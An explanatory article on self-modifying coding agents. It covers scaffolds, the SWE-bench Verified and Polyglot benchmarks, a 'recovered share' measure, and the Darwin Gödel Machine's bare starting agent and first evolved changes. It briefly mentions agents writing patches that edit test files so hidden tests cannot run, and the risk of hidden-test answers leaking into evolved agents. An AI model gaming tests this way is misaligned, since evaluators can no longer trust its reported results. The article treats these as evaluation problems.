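# Minimal starting agents in studies of self-modifying coding agents

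## Coding agents, their scaffolds and the bare starting agent

A self-modifying coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write software and can also rewrite its own source code. Researchers supply the first version, called the starting agent. Over many rounds, the agent rewrites its tools, prompts and workflow, and the researchers score the new versions on a set of programming tasks. The best version from a run is called the evolved agent. Many studies deliberately begin with a bare starting agent that has a short prompt and one or two crude tools, although people had already built better-equipped agents by hand. The evolved agents often score far higher than the starting agents, but some of that gain may come from restoring features that hand-built agents already had, rather than from new improvements.

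### How a coding agent works

The AI company Anthropic describes an agent as a language model together with the software scaffolding around it. The model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a test by itself. Its weights do not change while it works. The scaffold, which many papers from 2026 call a "harness", is ordinary code that connects the model to a computer. It assembles a prompt, scans the model's reply for a tool call, executes the call and adds the result to the next prompt. Scaffolds commonly provide a shell for running commands and an editor for viewing and changing files. This process repeats until the model submits its work or the conversation no longer fits in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can read at once. The agent's output is a patch, a set of changes to the files in a code repository.

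In one run that Anthropic published, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 12 steps to fix a reported bug. It listed the repository's files, then wrote and ran a small script that reproduced the bug. After changing the source code, it ran the script again and submitted the fix.

A model that diagnoses a fault correctly may still produce a good patch in one scaffold and a broken patch in another, because the scaffolds have different editing tools. Suppose the fault is one wrong line in a file of 1,500 lines. With Anthropic's string-replacement editor, the model writes the old passage and the new one, and the edit goes through only if the old passage occurs exactly once in the file. This takes a few dozen tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). With an editor that can only overwrite whole files, the model must write out all 1,500 lines again, perhaps 15,000 tokens, and a slip in any of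 the other 1,499 can break working code. Anthropic tried several ways of specifying edits and found string replacement the most reliable. A model that is fluent on the command line can also bypass a bad editor by editing files through the shell.

The scaffold also determines how much of the conversation history the model receives. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, ran one model on the same 169 tasks in two configurations of one scaffold. The control kept the whole conversation in the context window and stopped when the window was full. The alternative shortened old tool results and intervened when the model got stuck. In one run, a simple detector found at turn 32 that the model was repeating an earlier call and had not yet changed any source code, so the scaffold prompted it to try something else. From turn 60, the scaffold included only 512 characters of a 26,684-character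 tool result. With a window of 20,480 tokens, the model solved 43 tasks in the control configuration and 72 in the alternative. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the two results were close, as would be expected if the benefit came mostly from saving space.

### SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot

Most studies of self-modifying agents report scores on one or both of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each taken from a real GitHub issue in one of 12 Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and hidden tests grade its patch. Some of these tests fail on the old code, while others already pass and check that the patch doesn't break existing behavior. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

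SWE-bench Verified gets its name from a human review in which three experts checked each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, leaving 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently, in which reviewers found serious problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. Such recall distorts a ranking of models more than a comparison of scaffolds around one model, since every scaffold benefits from the same memory. However, it leaves fewer tasks on which a better scaffold could make a difference.

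On 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 led Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard with 97.0%, using only a shell, which leaves little room for higher scores. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

Polyglot comes from Aider (2024), an open-source coding tool. Its developers had seven models attempt all 697 exercises that the teaching site Exercism offers in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. They kept the 225 that three or fewer models solved. The exercises are much smaller than SWE-bench tasks and consist mostly of writing a solution in a single file. Unit tests check whether the solution is correct.

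The two benchmarks differ in how many graded attempts they allow. SWE-bench Verified scores are normally pass@1, the share of tasks solved with one submitted patch. The agent can write and run any number of its own tests before submitting, but it never sees the hidden tests used for grading. The Polyglot leaderboard uses pass@2. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* page, a model that fails its first attempt sees the unit-test results and may try once more. (Elsewhere, pass@2 usually means that at least one of two independent attempts succeeded, with no feedback between them.) An agent's pass@2 score on Polyglot cannot be lower than its first-attempt score and is usually higher, so a study that grades only first attempts cannot use leaderboard scores for the hand-built agents it compares against.

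Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, argued early on that the scaffold matters a great deal on such tests. They treated language models as a new kind of software user, built file-editing and navigation commands to suit them, and set a record of 12.5% on the original SWE-bench. For a later model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a shell, and 63.7% in the vendor's own scaffold. The conditions were not perfectly matched, but that alone is unlikely to explain an 11-point gap. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a gain of 14 to 16 points for Grok 4 when it moved from SWE-agent to the scaffold of its developer, xAI.

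Newer models seem to depend on the scaffold less. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning the agent with nothing changed. Taking the file-editing tools away from Claude Opus 5 changed the number of those tasks it solved by at most one. On a harder successor benchmark with 642 tasks, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 0.3% of the variation in outcomes to the scaffold and 2.7% to the model, though scaffolds could still differ by a few points. How much a missing tool lowers performance therefore probably depends on the model, so a starting agent that badly handicapped a model from 2024 might hardly slow down one from 2026.

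### The self-modification loop

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) bases its survey of the field on the distinction between an agent changing other software and an agent changing itself. Fixing a bug in a web framework leaves the agent as it was, but adding string replacement to its own editor changes how it works on every later task. The survey represents an agent as a triple, A = (S, H, θ), where S is assets such as memory and tools, H is the architecture, including the workflow, and θ is the model's weights. The systems relevant here keep θ fixed and search over S and H, which together make up the scaffold in the broad sense.

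One round of the search goes roughly like this:

1. Pick an agent from those found so far. In the first round there is only the starting agent.
2. Let it edit a copy of its own code, often after it has read the logs of tasks it failed.
3. Test the resulting child on benchmark tasks.
4. Keep the child or discard it, and begin again.

Systems differ mainly in how they select agents and which ones they keep. A strict system keeps a child only if it scores higher than its parent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the best-known example, kept every child that still ran and could still edit code. In either case, the agent being tested may also write the next version, so a clumsy editor can hinder it both on the benchmark and during self-modification.

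### Recovery and the recovered share

With the model fixed, a real gain has to come from the scaffold. People build scaffolds too, and so the natural yardstick for an evolved agent is a hand-built one that uses the same model. Recovery is the part of the gain that only brings the starting agent up to the hand-built agent's score. As a fraction of the whole gain it is the recovered share:

recovered share = (hand-built score − starting score) / (evolved score − starting score)

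In a hypothetical case, the starting agent solves 30% of the tasks, a hand-built agent with the same model solves 50%, and the evolved agent solves 55%. The search gained 25 percentage points, but 20 of those only brought the agent up to the hand-built score, so the recovered share is 20/25, or 0.8. A paper could truthfully report a rise from 30% to 55%, but somebody who already had the hand-built agent would gain only 5 points.

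If the evolved agent instead stops at 45%, the share becomes 20/15, or about 1.33. A share above 1 means that the evolved agent still scored below the hand-built one, so the whole gain was recovery. A share of 0 means that the starting agent matched the hand-built agent, and a negative share means that it scored higher, provided the search improved the score. If the search gained only a point or two, the denominator is so small that the share is best ignored.

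### What can go wrong with the measure

All three scores have to come from the same model. Liu and Han found that the scaffold OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below two other scaffolds with one model and 14 points above one of them with another, although the two comparisons used different sets of tasks. Using a hand-built agent's score from a different model could therefore change the share substantially, or even reverse its sign.

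The tasks have to match as well, and results labelled "SWE-bench Verified" may cover different subsets. Epoch AI's results cover 484 of the 500 tasks, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. Scores also rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, and the SWE-bench team warns that results from releases 1.x and 2.x of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable. The choice of hand-built agent also affects the recovered share. The two scaffolds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11 points apart, and in a run that gained 25 points, replacing one hand-built agent with another that far apart would shift the share by more than 0.4.

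Even a well-matched comparison is noisy. If an agent solves a fraction p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is √(p(1−p)/n), which measures how far the score would typically stray by chance. In percentage points:

| Tasks | Standard error at a score of 30% | At a score of 50% | Difference between two independent scores near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| 200 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
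| 500 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The recovered share combines three such scores, so the noise in each adds to its error. In the invented example, with 200 tasks and independent errors, the share of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.18, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 1.15. With 50 tasks the standard error doubles to about 0.37, and the estimate is of very little use.

Running all the agents on the same tasks cancels part of the noise, because a hard task is usually hard for all of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models question by question for this reason. Scores still vary by chance from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.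 Liu and Han calculate that a paired comparison on 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points four times in five. The full benchmark would therefore be just about large enough to detect the invented agent's 5-point lead over its hand-built rival, but a sample of 50 tasks would be too small.

Choosing the evolved agent from many candidates can also bias its score, and larger samples reduce this bias but don't eliminate it. The winning candidate tends to have been lucky. If its published score comes from the same tasks used to select it, that score will tend to be too high and the recovered share too low. Zhou and colleagues ask for comparisons on held-out tasks, which the search has never used.

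Finally, two agents can reach the same score for different reasons. For example, a hand-built agent and an evolved agent might both solve 50% of the tasks. The hand-built agent's score may come from string replacement, while the evolved agent still overwrites whole files but writes three patches for every task and submits the most promising one. The formula would count the entire gain as recovery, even though the search had restored none of the features that people had built. Detecting this requires reading the code that the run added and, preferably, testing the agent again with single features removed.

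## Why researchers start from a bare agent

Zhang and colleagues kept the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent "intentionally lightweight" so that they could clearly demonstrate self-improvement from a simple starting point. If an agent begins with only a shell and a crude editor, anything else in the evolved agent must have been added during the run.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, have a narrower purpose. Their system, TRIAGE, evolves a separate scaffold for each combination of eight programming languages and three models, and they wanted to know what the search would add to each one. The starting agent has a shell, a two-sentence system prompt, the task text and instructions for submitting a patch. It has no advice about running tests, building the project or keeping changes small, so they argue that any such rule in an evolved agent must come from the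 agent's own attempts at tasks.

That inference is a little too strong, because an empty prompt prevents copying from the starting agent but not from other sources. The model that writes the new rules was trained on a great deal of human programming advice, and "run the failing test before you submit" is very standard advice. Other parts of the system also contain human guidance. TRIAGE sorts failures into categories that its designers defined, one of which covers patches that edit test files and so prevent the hidden tests from running. The model also sees a table of suggested remedies, which lists searching with grep and making minimal edits for an agent that runs out of budget.

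### Practical reasons

Two other likely reasons are practical. Zhang and colleagues state neither, but both follow from how their system works.

One reason researchers start from a bare agent is that its code is short. In one study, before each self-modification, OpenAI's o1 model proposes one improvement based on a long prompt containing the agent's own code, the log of a task it failed, the patch it submitted, and the hidden tests and their results. A small codebase leaves more room in the prompt for the other material. Larger codebases are workable but slower to modify. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, began with a much fuller agent called SICA, and one round of self-modification could take it about an hour. They gave it sub-agents partly to stop its context from filling up.

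A low first score also makes gains easier to measure. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested most of its SWE-bench candidates on at most 60 tasks. With that few tasks, a rise from 20% to 50% is easy to detect, but a 5-point improvement on a strong agent would be hard to distinguish from random variation. The number of tasks needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting 5 points takes roughly 36 times as many tasks as detecting 30, and a run on SWE-bench already took about two weeks.

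However, a low score does not guarantee that a better scaffold will help, because it doesn't measure what share of the failures a different scaffold could fix. On Polyglot, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised o3-mini's score from 14.2% to 30.7%. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the same two agents, the starting agent solved 32.0% and the evolved one 33.3%. Claude gained little even though about two thirds of the exercises were still unsolved. Perhaps the starting scaffold had held o3-mini back more than Claude, or perhaps the search had fitted the scaffold to o3-mini.

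### Starting small in earlier searches

The practice is older than language-model agents. *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) introduced NEAT, a method that evolves a neural network's structure along with its connection weights. Every network starts without hidden nodes, the units between input and output. Mutations then add a connection between two existing nodes or split a connection and put a new node in the middle.

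Stanley and Miikkulainen started NEAT with small networks to make the search faster, because a small network has fewer weights to tune. Many earlier systems had started from random structures. Stanley and Miikkulainen objected that the search then had to spend effort removing untested nodes and connections. They checked the claim by removing components of NEAT one at a time, and found that the full method solved a pole-balancing problem five times faster than the best method with a fixed structure. In a follow-up, *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011), they had evolving robot controllers duel each other. Networks that could grow found more sophisticated strategies than networks of fixed size.

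This argument only partly carries over to coding agents. NEAT's minimal start avoids untested structure, but a string-replacement editor in a hand-built agent has already been tested heavily. Adding a tool to a scaffold also doesn't give the search another numerical weight to tune. NEAT therefore gives a good reason to prefer a small start to a random one, but a much weaker reason to prefer a small start to a working design.

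Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, went further and started from empty programs. They wanted to reduce human bias. Earlier automated searches had built neural networks from expert-designed layers, which tilted the results toward what experts already knew. AutoML-Zero's search fills each program's three functions, for setup, prediction and learning, with basic mathematical operations. In each cycle, it picks the best of a few randomly chosen programs, adds a mutated copy to the population and discards the oldest program. Good programs are extremely rare in this search space. Even for linear regression in a narrowed space, random sampling found only one acceptable program in ten million.

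The blank start was meant to show that a search could find whole learning algorithms with very little human design. Starting from empty programs, the search found known techniques such as normalized gradients and weight averaging. In a separate comparison with human work, Real and colleagues tuned two hand-designed algorithms, using as much computing power as they had spent on discovering and tuning the evolved one. On held-out image-classification tasks, the evolved algorithm scored 84.1% and the better hand-designed one, a two-layer neural network, scored 82.2%. The network was a modest baseline because the search space could not express convolutions, which the best image models relied on.

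To study how algorithms adapt to conditions such as a shortage of training data, the same researchers started from a working neural network instead of an empty program because it saved time. They also acknowledged that starting from an empty program does not remove all human influence. For instance, their framework processed one example at a time, which ruled out techniques that work on batches of examples.

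The closest ancestor of today's self-modifying agents is STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, which Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built around GPT-4. It starts from a "seed improver", a short program that takes a piece of code and a scoring function, asks the model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Because the improver is itself a piece of code, it can work on itself:

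I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

Here I_t is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û is a function that scores an improver by the average quality of the solutions it produces on a set of tasks.

Zelikman and colleagues kept the seed simple to give GPT-4 as much creative freedom as possible, to avoid confusing prompts in which code contains prompts that contain more code, and to save tokens. They tried other seed prompts and chose the one that seemed to get the most novel proposals from GPT-4. They were not aiming for a low score, and the seed had to be good enough to make some progress on an ordinary task.

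GPT-4 wrote improvers that used beam search, genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. One improver that had evolved on a single type of puzzle scored 75.1% on a different problem, satisfying random logical formulas, compared with 21.2% for the seed. With GPT-3.5, only 12% of runs improved the score by at least 3%, so the simple seed worked only with a sufficiently capable model. Despite the large gains with GPT-4, Zelikman and colleagues wrote that they did not believe STOP's scaffolds were better than those that experts had engineered by hand.

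### What a bare start can show

If an evolved agent beats its starting agent on tasks that the search never used, the loop has found useful changes. A shared starting agent also lets researchers compare different loops. On SWE-bench, the full Darwin Gödel Machine reached 50.0%, compared with 39.0% for a version in which the original agent wrote every modification and 23.0% for a version that kept only the latest working agent. All three began with the same agent, so its weakness cannot explain the differences in their scores.

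Traceability is a less convincing reason to start from a bare agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive records each agent's parent, so people can trace each change to the round that introduced it, but the same kind of records would make changes to a strong starting agent just as traceable. A bare start mainly makes the changes easier to interpret, since fewer old features can interact with the new ones.

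Knowing when a feature was added also doesn't show how much it contributed. In TRIAGE, every set of edits comes with a list of the failures that prompted it and a prediction of which tasks it will fix. The next round scores the set as a whole, so a useless rule can survive alongside a useful one. Real and colleagues addressed this problem by deleting parts of their evolved algorithms and by inserting those parts into simpler ones. Running the same test on a coding agent is expensive, but it shows much more clearly how much each feature contributes.

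Improvement from a bare start does not by itself show that a self-modification loop can outperform human design. Suppose a search raises an agent's score from 20% to 50%. A hand-built agent using the same model might score 30%, 50% or 70%, so the evolved agent could be better, equal or worse. Researchers have to test the hand-built agent to find out which.

### The case for a strong start

Robeyns and colleagues wanted to study agents that people might use, so they gave SICA tools, several sub-agents and an overseer, which is a separate model call that checks for stuck agents. A strong start also has an advantage that they do not mention. If the starting agent already matches the best hand-built agent with the same model, any gain exceeds what hand-built agents have achieved with that model.

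Starting from a strong agent may leave little room for improvement. Robeyns and colleagues also ran their loop on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, where o3-mini alone scored 87% and 79%. The whole agent system averaged 76% and hardly improved. In many runs the main agent handed the question to a sub-agent that used o3-mini. They suspect that some of the reasoning aids the search added interrupted the model's reasoning. The strength here came mostly from the model, but a strong scaffold would presumably cause a similar problem on coding tasks by leaving fewer failures for the search to fix.

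Another drawback of a more developed starting agent is that later versions can inherit its design choices. Robeyns and colleagues found that the first ideas in a run heavily influenced later ones, which were often variations on the same theme. Features already in the starting agent would probably have the same effect, although the researchers did not test this. The STOP experiments suggest that inheritance can be weak when a language model does the rewriting. GPT-4 often deleted constraints that people had written into the seed improver, giving simplification as the reason.

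The most direct way to weigh these drawbacks would be to run the same search from a bare agent and from a strong one, with the same model and budget, and compare the final scores. A higher score from the bare start would be good evidence that the strong agent's inherited design had held its search back. Zelikman and colleagues left a deeper analysis of alternative seeds to future work.

### Three kinds of bareness

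A starting agent can have few tools, weak versions of common tools, or little written guidance. These often get lumped together as "minimal", but an agent can be bare in one respect and well equipped in another:

| Starting agent | Tools | Weak versions | Written guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Shell and editor | Editor overwrites whole files | Brief: where the code is, what to fix, how to test |
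| SICA | Several, plus sub-agents | Editor overwrites whole files | Long: step-by-step working methods |
| TRIAGE | Shell only | None | Two sentences and submission steps |

Missing tools, weak tools and missing guidance each call for a different comparison. A missing tool may do little harm if the model can do the same job through the shell. A weak tool can do more harm, because the model may keep using it when the shell would work better. The natural comparison for an agent with a weak tool is a hand-built agent with an ordinary editor, and replacing the weak tool is very likely to be recovery. The best comparison for missing guidance is an agent with the same tools and a better prompt. TRIAGE comes close to this, since its hand-built comparison is mini-SWE-agent, which also has only a shell.

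Counting tools is a poor way to judge how bare an agent is. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent solved 19.0% of a 200-task sample from SWE-bench Verified. Mini-SWE-agent has one fewer tool but is listed at 52.8% with the same model. Differences in samples and run limits probably can't explain a gap of more than 30 points.

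## What the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent lacked

Since mini-SWE-agent did far better with no file editor at all, the editor in the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent is the first suspect.

### Two tools and a short prompt

Zhang and colleagues printed the tool descriptions that the model receives. One tool runs commands in a bash shell, which keeps its state between calls and has no internet access but can install common packages. The other is the editor, which has three commands:

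- `view` shows a whole file with line numbers, or lists a directory two levels deep.
- `create` makes a new file and fails if the file already exists.
- `edit` replaces the entire contents of an existing file with text that the model supplies.

The editor cannot change part of a file or show a chosen range of lines. It also cuts off long output and marks the cut, so a model viewing a very long file may see only part of it and have to read the rest through the shell. If the model overwrote the file based on the shortened view, it would probably delete code it had never seen.

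The task prompt is only a few sentences long. It gives the repository's location, the text of the GitHub issue and a description of how to run the project's tests. It then instructs the model to change the files to address the problem and states that the dependencies are already in place. It doesn't suggest any order of work.

The starting code already contained functions for running a project's existing tests, scoring the results, and choosing among several candidate patches. The function that handled a task used none of them and ran the model only once. A later version that wrote several patches and picked the best could therefore build on these human-written functions.

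### The cost of overwriting a whole file

Suppose a fix changes one line in a 1,200-line file, with about 10 tokens per line. String replacement takes roughly 100 output tokens, including the file path and a few neighboring lines. Overwriting the whole file takes about 12,000, or 120 times as many.

The extra cost is a minor problem. The overwrite would cost 18 cents and the replacement a fraction of a cent at $15 per million output tokens, the price given in Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* announcement of June 2024. Zhang and colleagues estimated that testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350, or almost $6 per task, so a few 18-cent edits would add little.

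The limit on the length of a single response matters more. For SWE-bench, Zhang and colleagues used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Google Cloud's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2* page lists its maximum output as 8,000 tokens. For the June version, Anthropic set a default of 4,096 tokens and allowed 8,192 if the request included a special header. The 12,000-token file exceeds all of these limits. The model can't write the file in two halves either, because `create` doesn't work on existing files and a second `edit` would overwrite the first.

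At 10 tokens a line, the editor stops working once a file reaches a little under 800 lines, or about 400 if the agent's code used a cap of 4,096 tokens. Several core modules of Django, a Python web framework, are much longer than that, and 153 of the 200 SWE-bench tasks in the study come from Django.

Files that do fit still take up space in the context window. Viewing a 600-line file adds about 6,000 tokens to the conversation, and overwriting it adds another 6,000. If the model needs three more tries to get the fix right, the total reaches 30,000 tokens, out of a window of 200,000. Making those three tries with string replacements would add about 300 tokens instead of 18,000. The starting agent could not shorten a conversation that outgrew the window, so the next request to the model failed with an error.

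### Editing through the shell

The model could avoid the editor altogether by using the shell. The shell tool's description gives `sed -n 10,25p` as a way to read lines 10 to 25 of a file, which makes up for the missing line ranges. `sed` can also edit files. For example, `sed -i '812s/<=/</' query.py` replaces the first `<=` on line 812 with `<`, and it takes even fewer tokens than string replacement.

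However, `sed` is easier to get wrong. The model has to escape special characters, such as slashes and brackets, and line numbers shift whenever an earlier edit adds or removes a line. If the pattern matches nothing, `sed` normally leaves the file unchanged without reporting an error. A string-replacement editor like Anthropic's returns an error message when the old passage is missing or occurs more than once, so the model can try again. A short Python script can do the same job safely, but the model has to write one without being told to.

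The score doesn't measure how often the model edited files through the shell. Zhang and colleagues released the starting agent's SWE-bench logs with their code, and counting the shell edits in those logs would be a simple first check on how much the editor mattered.

The editor was much less of a handicap when the agent worked on its own code. The agent's main file had 203 lines and the file containing the editor had 155, so each took at most about 2,000 tokens to write out. The agent could therefore improve its editor by overwriting the whole file, even though the same tool could not handle a long Django module.

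### Anthropic's agent for the same model

Anthropic had already published an agent for the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that, like the starting agent, had only a shell and an editor. The descriptions of the two agents' shell tools match word for word, including the `sed` hint. Zhang and colleagues probably took the shell tool from Anthropic's agent and paired it with a simpler editor.

The starting agent may have inherited some careful human work from Anthropic, which tested its tool descriptions on a range of tasks, looked for ways models misunderstood them, and reworded them. Anthropic's editor accepts only absolute file paths, because models sometimes got relative paths wrong after changing directory. The starting agent's editor also asks for absolute paths, but it lacks string replacement, the editing method Anthropic had found most reliable.

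String replacement has since become common, though it isn't the only good design. Willison (2026), a software developer, points out that Claude's editing tool uses search and replace, while OpenAI's Codex uses `apply_patch`, which OpenAI trains its models to use. When Willison had Claude Fable 5 write a simple coding agent, its first attempt included exact string replacement. The best editor may depend on the model, but overwriting the whole file is a poor choice for long files with any model.

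The prompts also differ. The blog post *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) reproduces Anthropic's, which suggests five steps:

1. Explore the repository.
2. Write a script that reproduces the error, and run it.
3. Edit the source code.
4. Run the script again to confirm the fix.
5. Think about edge cases and handle them too.

Anthropic's prompt also encourages long reasoning, asks for minimal changes to non-test files, and says the model need not change the tests. The starting agent's prompt has none of this, but unlike Anthropic's, it explains how to run the project's tests. The lack of guidance about changing tests may have mattered, since a check added later in the search rejected patches that were empty or changed only tests.

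Anthropic's agent was simple, but it solved 49% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, beating the previous best result of 45%.

### OpenHands and the size of the gap

Anthropic's 49% is a score on the whole benchmark, whereas Zhang and colleagues used at most 200 tasks. For a comparison on those tasks, they chose OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. In April 2025, the CodeAct v2.1 version of OpenHands was the highest-scoring open-source entry that the SWE-bench team had reproduced. It also used the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

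OpenHands closely resembles Anthropic's agent. According to *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, it reused Anthropic's prompt and the editor's description and code. The only two differences the blog post reports are that OpenHands added a short system message and worded its shell tool's description differently.

| | Starting agent | Anthropic's agent | OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
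| Changing an existing file | Whole-file overwrite | String replacement | String replacement (same editor) |
| Steps suggested in the prompt | None | Five | The same five |
| Score on all 500 tasks | Not reported | 49.0% | 53.0% |
| Score on the study's tasks | 20.0% | Not reported | 51.0% |

The 4-point difference between the two hand-built agents may be mostly luck. The agents had 205 solved tasks in common. OpenHands alone solved another 60, and Anthropic's agent alone solved another 40. With 100 tasks solved by only one agent, the difference has a standard error of about 2 points, so OpenHands's lead is only just large enough to suggest a real advantage.

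OpenHands scored this well despite a mistake in its prompt. One sentence gave the repository's correct location, but another pointed to a folder, `/repo`, that did not exist. In several runs the model searched for the missing folder, and in at least one it considered creating it.

The study's 200 tasks come from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects: 153 from Django, 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx and 22 from the astronomy library astropy. They seem slightly harder than the other 300, since OpenHands solved 102 of them, or 51.0%, compared with 54.3% of the rest. Anthropic's agent would probably have scored in the high 40s on the same 200 tasks.

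Zhang and colleagues do not say how many tasks they tested the starting agent on when it scored 20.0%. Under their testing rules, an agent moved on to the full 200 tasks only if it solved more than 40% of the first 60, so the starting agent should have stopped at 60, with 12 solved. But they compare its score with another agent's 24.5%, which is 49 tasks out of 200 but isn't a whole number of tasks out of 60. They may therefore have tested the starting agent on all 200 as well, in which case it solved 40.

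The starting agent scored 20.0%, 31 points below OpenHands, and the gap is large whether that score comes from 60 tasks or 200. The standard error of the score is 5.2 points with 60 tasks and 2.8 with 200. If the score does come from 60 tasks, the two agents were tested on different mixes of tasks, because the first 60 contain 35 Django tasks, 25 Sphinx tasks and none from astropy. That difference could shift the gap by several points but is very unlikely to account for most of it.

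### Other possible causes

Changing the model barely changed the starting agent's score. On the 200 tasks, it scored 20.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 19.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 23.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini. In Anthropic's own scaffolds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 15 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those scaffolds may have differed, but a newer model should still have made some difference. The similar scores suggest that the starting agent's scaffold, or how the researchers ran it, limited its performance.

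The missing string replacement cannot fully explain the gap, because mini-SWE-agent doesn't have it either. The starting agent's editor may have been worse than having none, or much of the gap may come from something other than editing.

The prompt is one possible explanation. It didn't ask the model to reproduce the bug, and a model that never does so is less likely to notice that its fix doesn't work. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have written scripts to reproduce bugs without being asked, and OpenHands scored high despite the confusing folder name in its prompt.

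Zhang and colleagues also put a strict time limit on each execution in the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agents ran. Anthropic let its agent continue until the model decided that it was finished or the context window was full, and many of its successful runs took hundreds of turns. A time limit would also make the editor's weakness worse. At 60 tokens a second, overwriting a 600-line file would take 100 seconds, compared with less than two for a string replacement.

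Differences in setup could have contributed too. Anthropic found that in some failed tasks, the model had behaved correctly but the environment was faulty or the installation patches had been applied twice. Fixing such problems raises an agent's score without changing its tools or prompt.

The editor still seems the most likely main cause of the 31-point gap, since it was the largest difference in tools and could not write out many of the files involved. But Anthropic's agent and OpenHands also differed from the starting agent in their prompts and running conditions, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap each difference caused.

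Changing one feature of the starting agent at a time would separate the effects of its editor and its prompt. One version could drop the editor and keep only the shell, a second could use Anthropic's editor, and a third could keep the old editor but use Anthropic's prompt. If the first version scored much higher, the weak editor had been lowering the score. If only the second did, the model needed a good editor. Testing all three versions on 200 tasks would have cost about $3,500, based on Zhang and colleagues' estimate of $350 for 60 tasks, compared with about $22,000 for a full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

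The result would also depend on the replacement editor. Zhang and colleagues found that different implementations of finer-grained editing could lead to very different performance, so poor results with one editor would not show that editing was unimportant. The test would also need an old model, because Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5 hardly needs editing tools.

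## What the winning SWE-bench agent added

No test changes one feature at a time, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run partly makes up for that. Six modifications separate the starting agent from the best agent, and Zhang and colleagues printed the code for all six. The code shows what the search added and in what order, but their text gives a score for only one of the agents in between.

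### The search procedure

The search keeps an archive of agents, which at first holds only the starting agent. In each of 80 iterations, it picks a parent from the archive, and the parent writes one modified copy of itself. The choice of parent is random but weighted. An agent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and has n children that can still edit code gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

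and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A childless agent that solves 50% of its tasks has a weight of 0.5, about ten times the 0.047 of a childless agent that solves 20%. Once the stronger agent has ten working children, its weight drops to 0.045, and the search is slightly more likely to pick the weaker one. Even a poor agent therefore keeps some chance of having descendants.

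OpenAI's o1 then reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one improvement, written as a GitHub issue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, running in the parent's scaffold, implements it. Zhang and colleagues also told o1 that common tools such as file editing are easy for the agent to use, that unusual tools may need explicit instructions, and that every tool should work in any repository. This advice probably steered the search toward the kinds of features that people had already built.

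o1 also saw the hidden tests for the failed task, so answers to particular tasks could have leaked into the agents. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and modifications by hand and found no sign of this. The six changes behind the best agent contain nothing specific to one task or project.

Each new agent first attempts 10 tasks, mainly to show that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts another 50. An agent that solves more than 40% of the combined 60 attempts 140 more. Of the 80 new agents, 41 could still edit code and entered the archive.

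### The six changes

The search first added a check on the finished patch. If the patch was empty or changed only test files, the agent reset the repository and tried again, with at most three attempts in total. A file counts as a test file if its path begins with `tests/` or `test_` or ends in `_test.py`. That works for Django and Sphinx, which keep their tests in a top-level folder. Astropy keeps its tests in folders deeper inside the package, so a patch that changed only those tests would have passed. A patch containing only a leftover script for reproducing the bug would also have passed.

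Next, the editor's `view` command gained the option of showing a range of lines.

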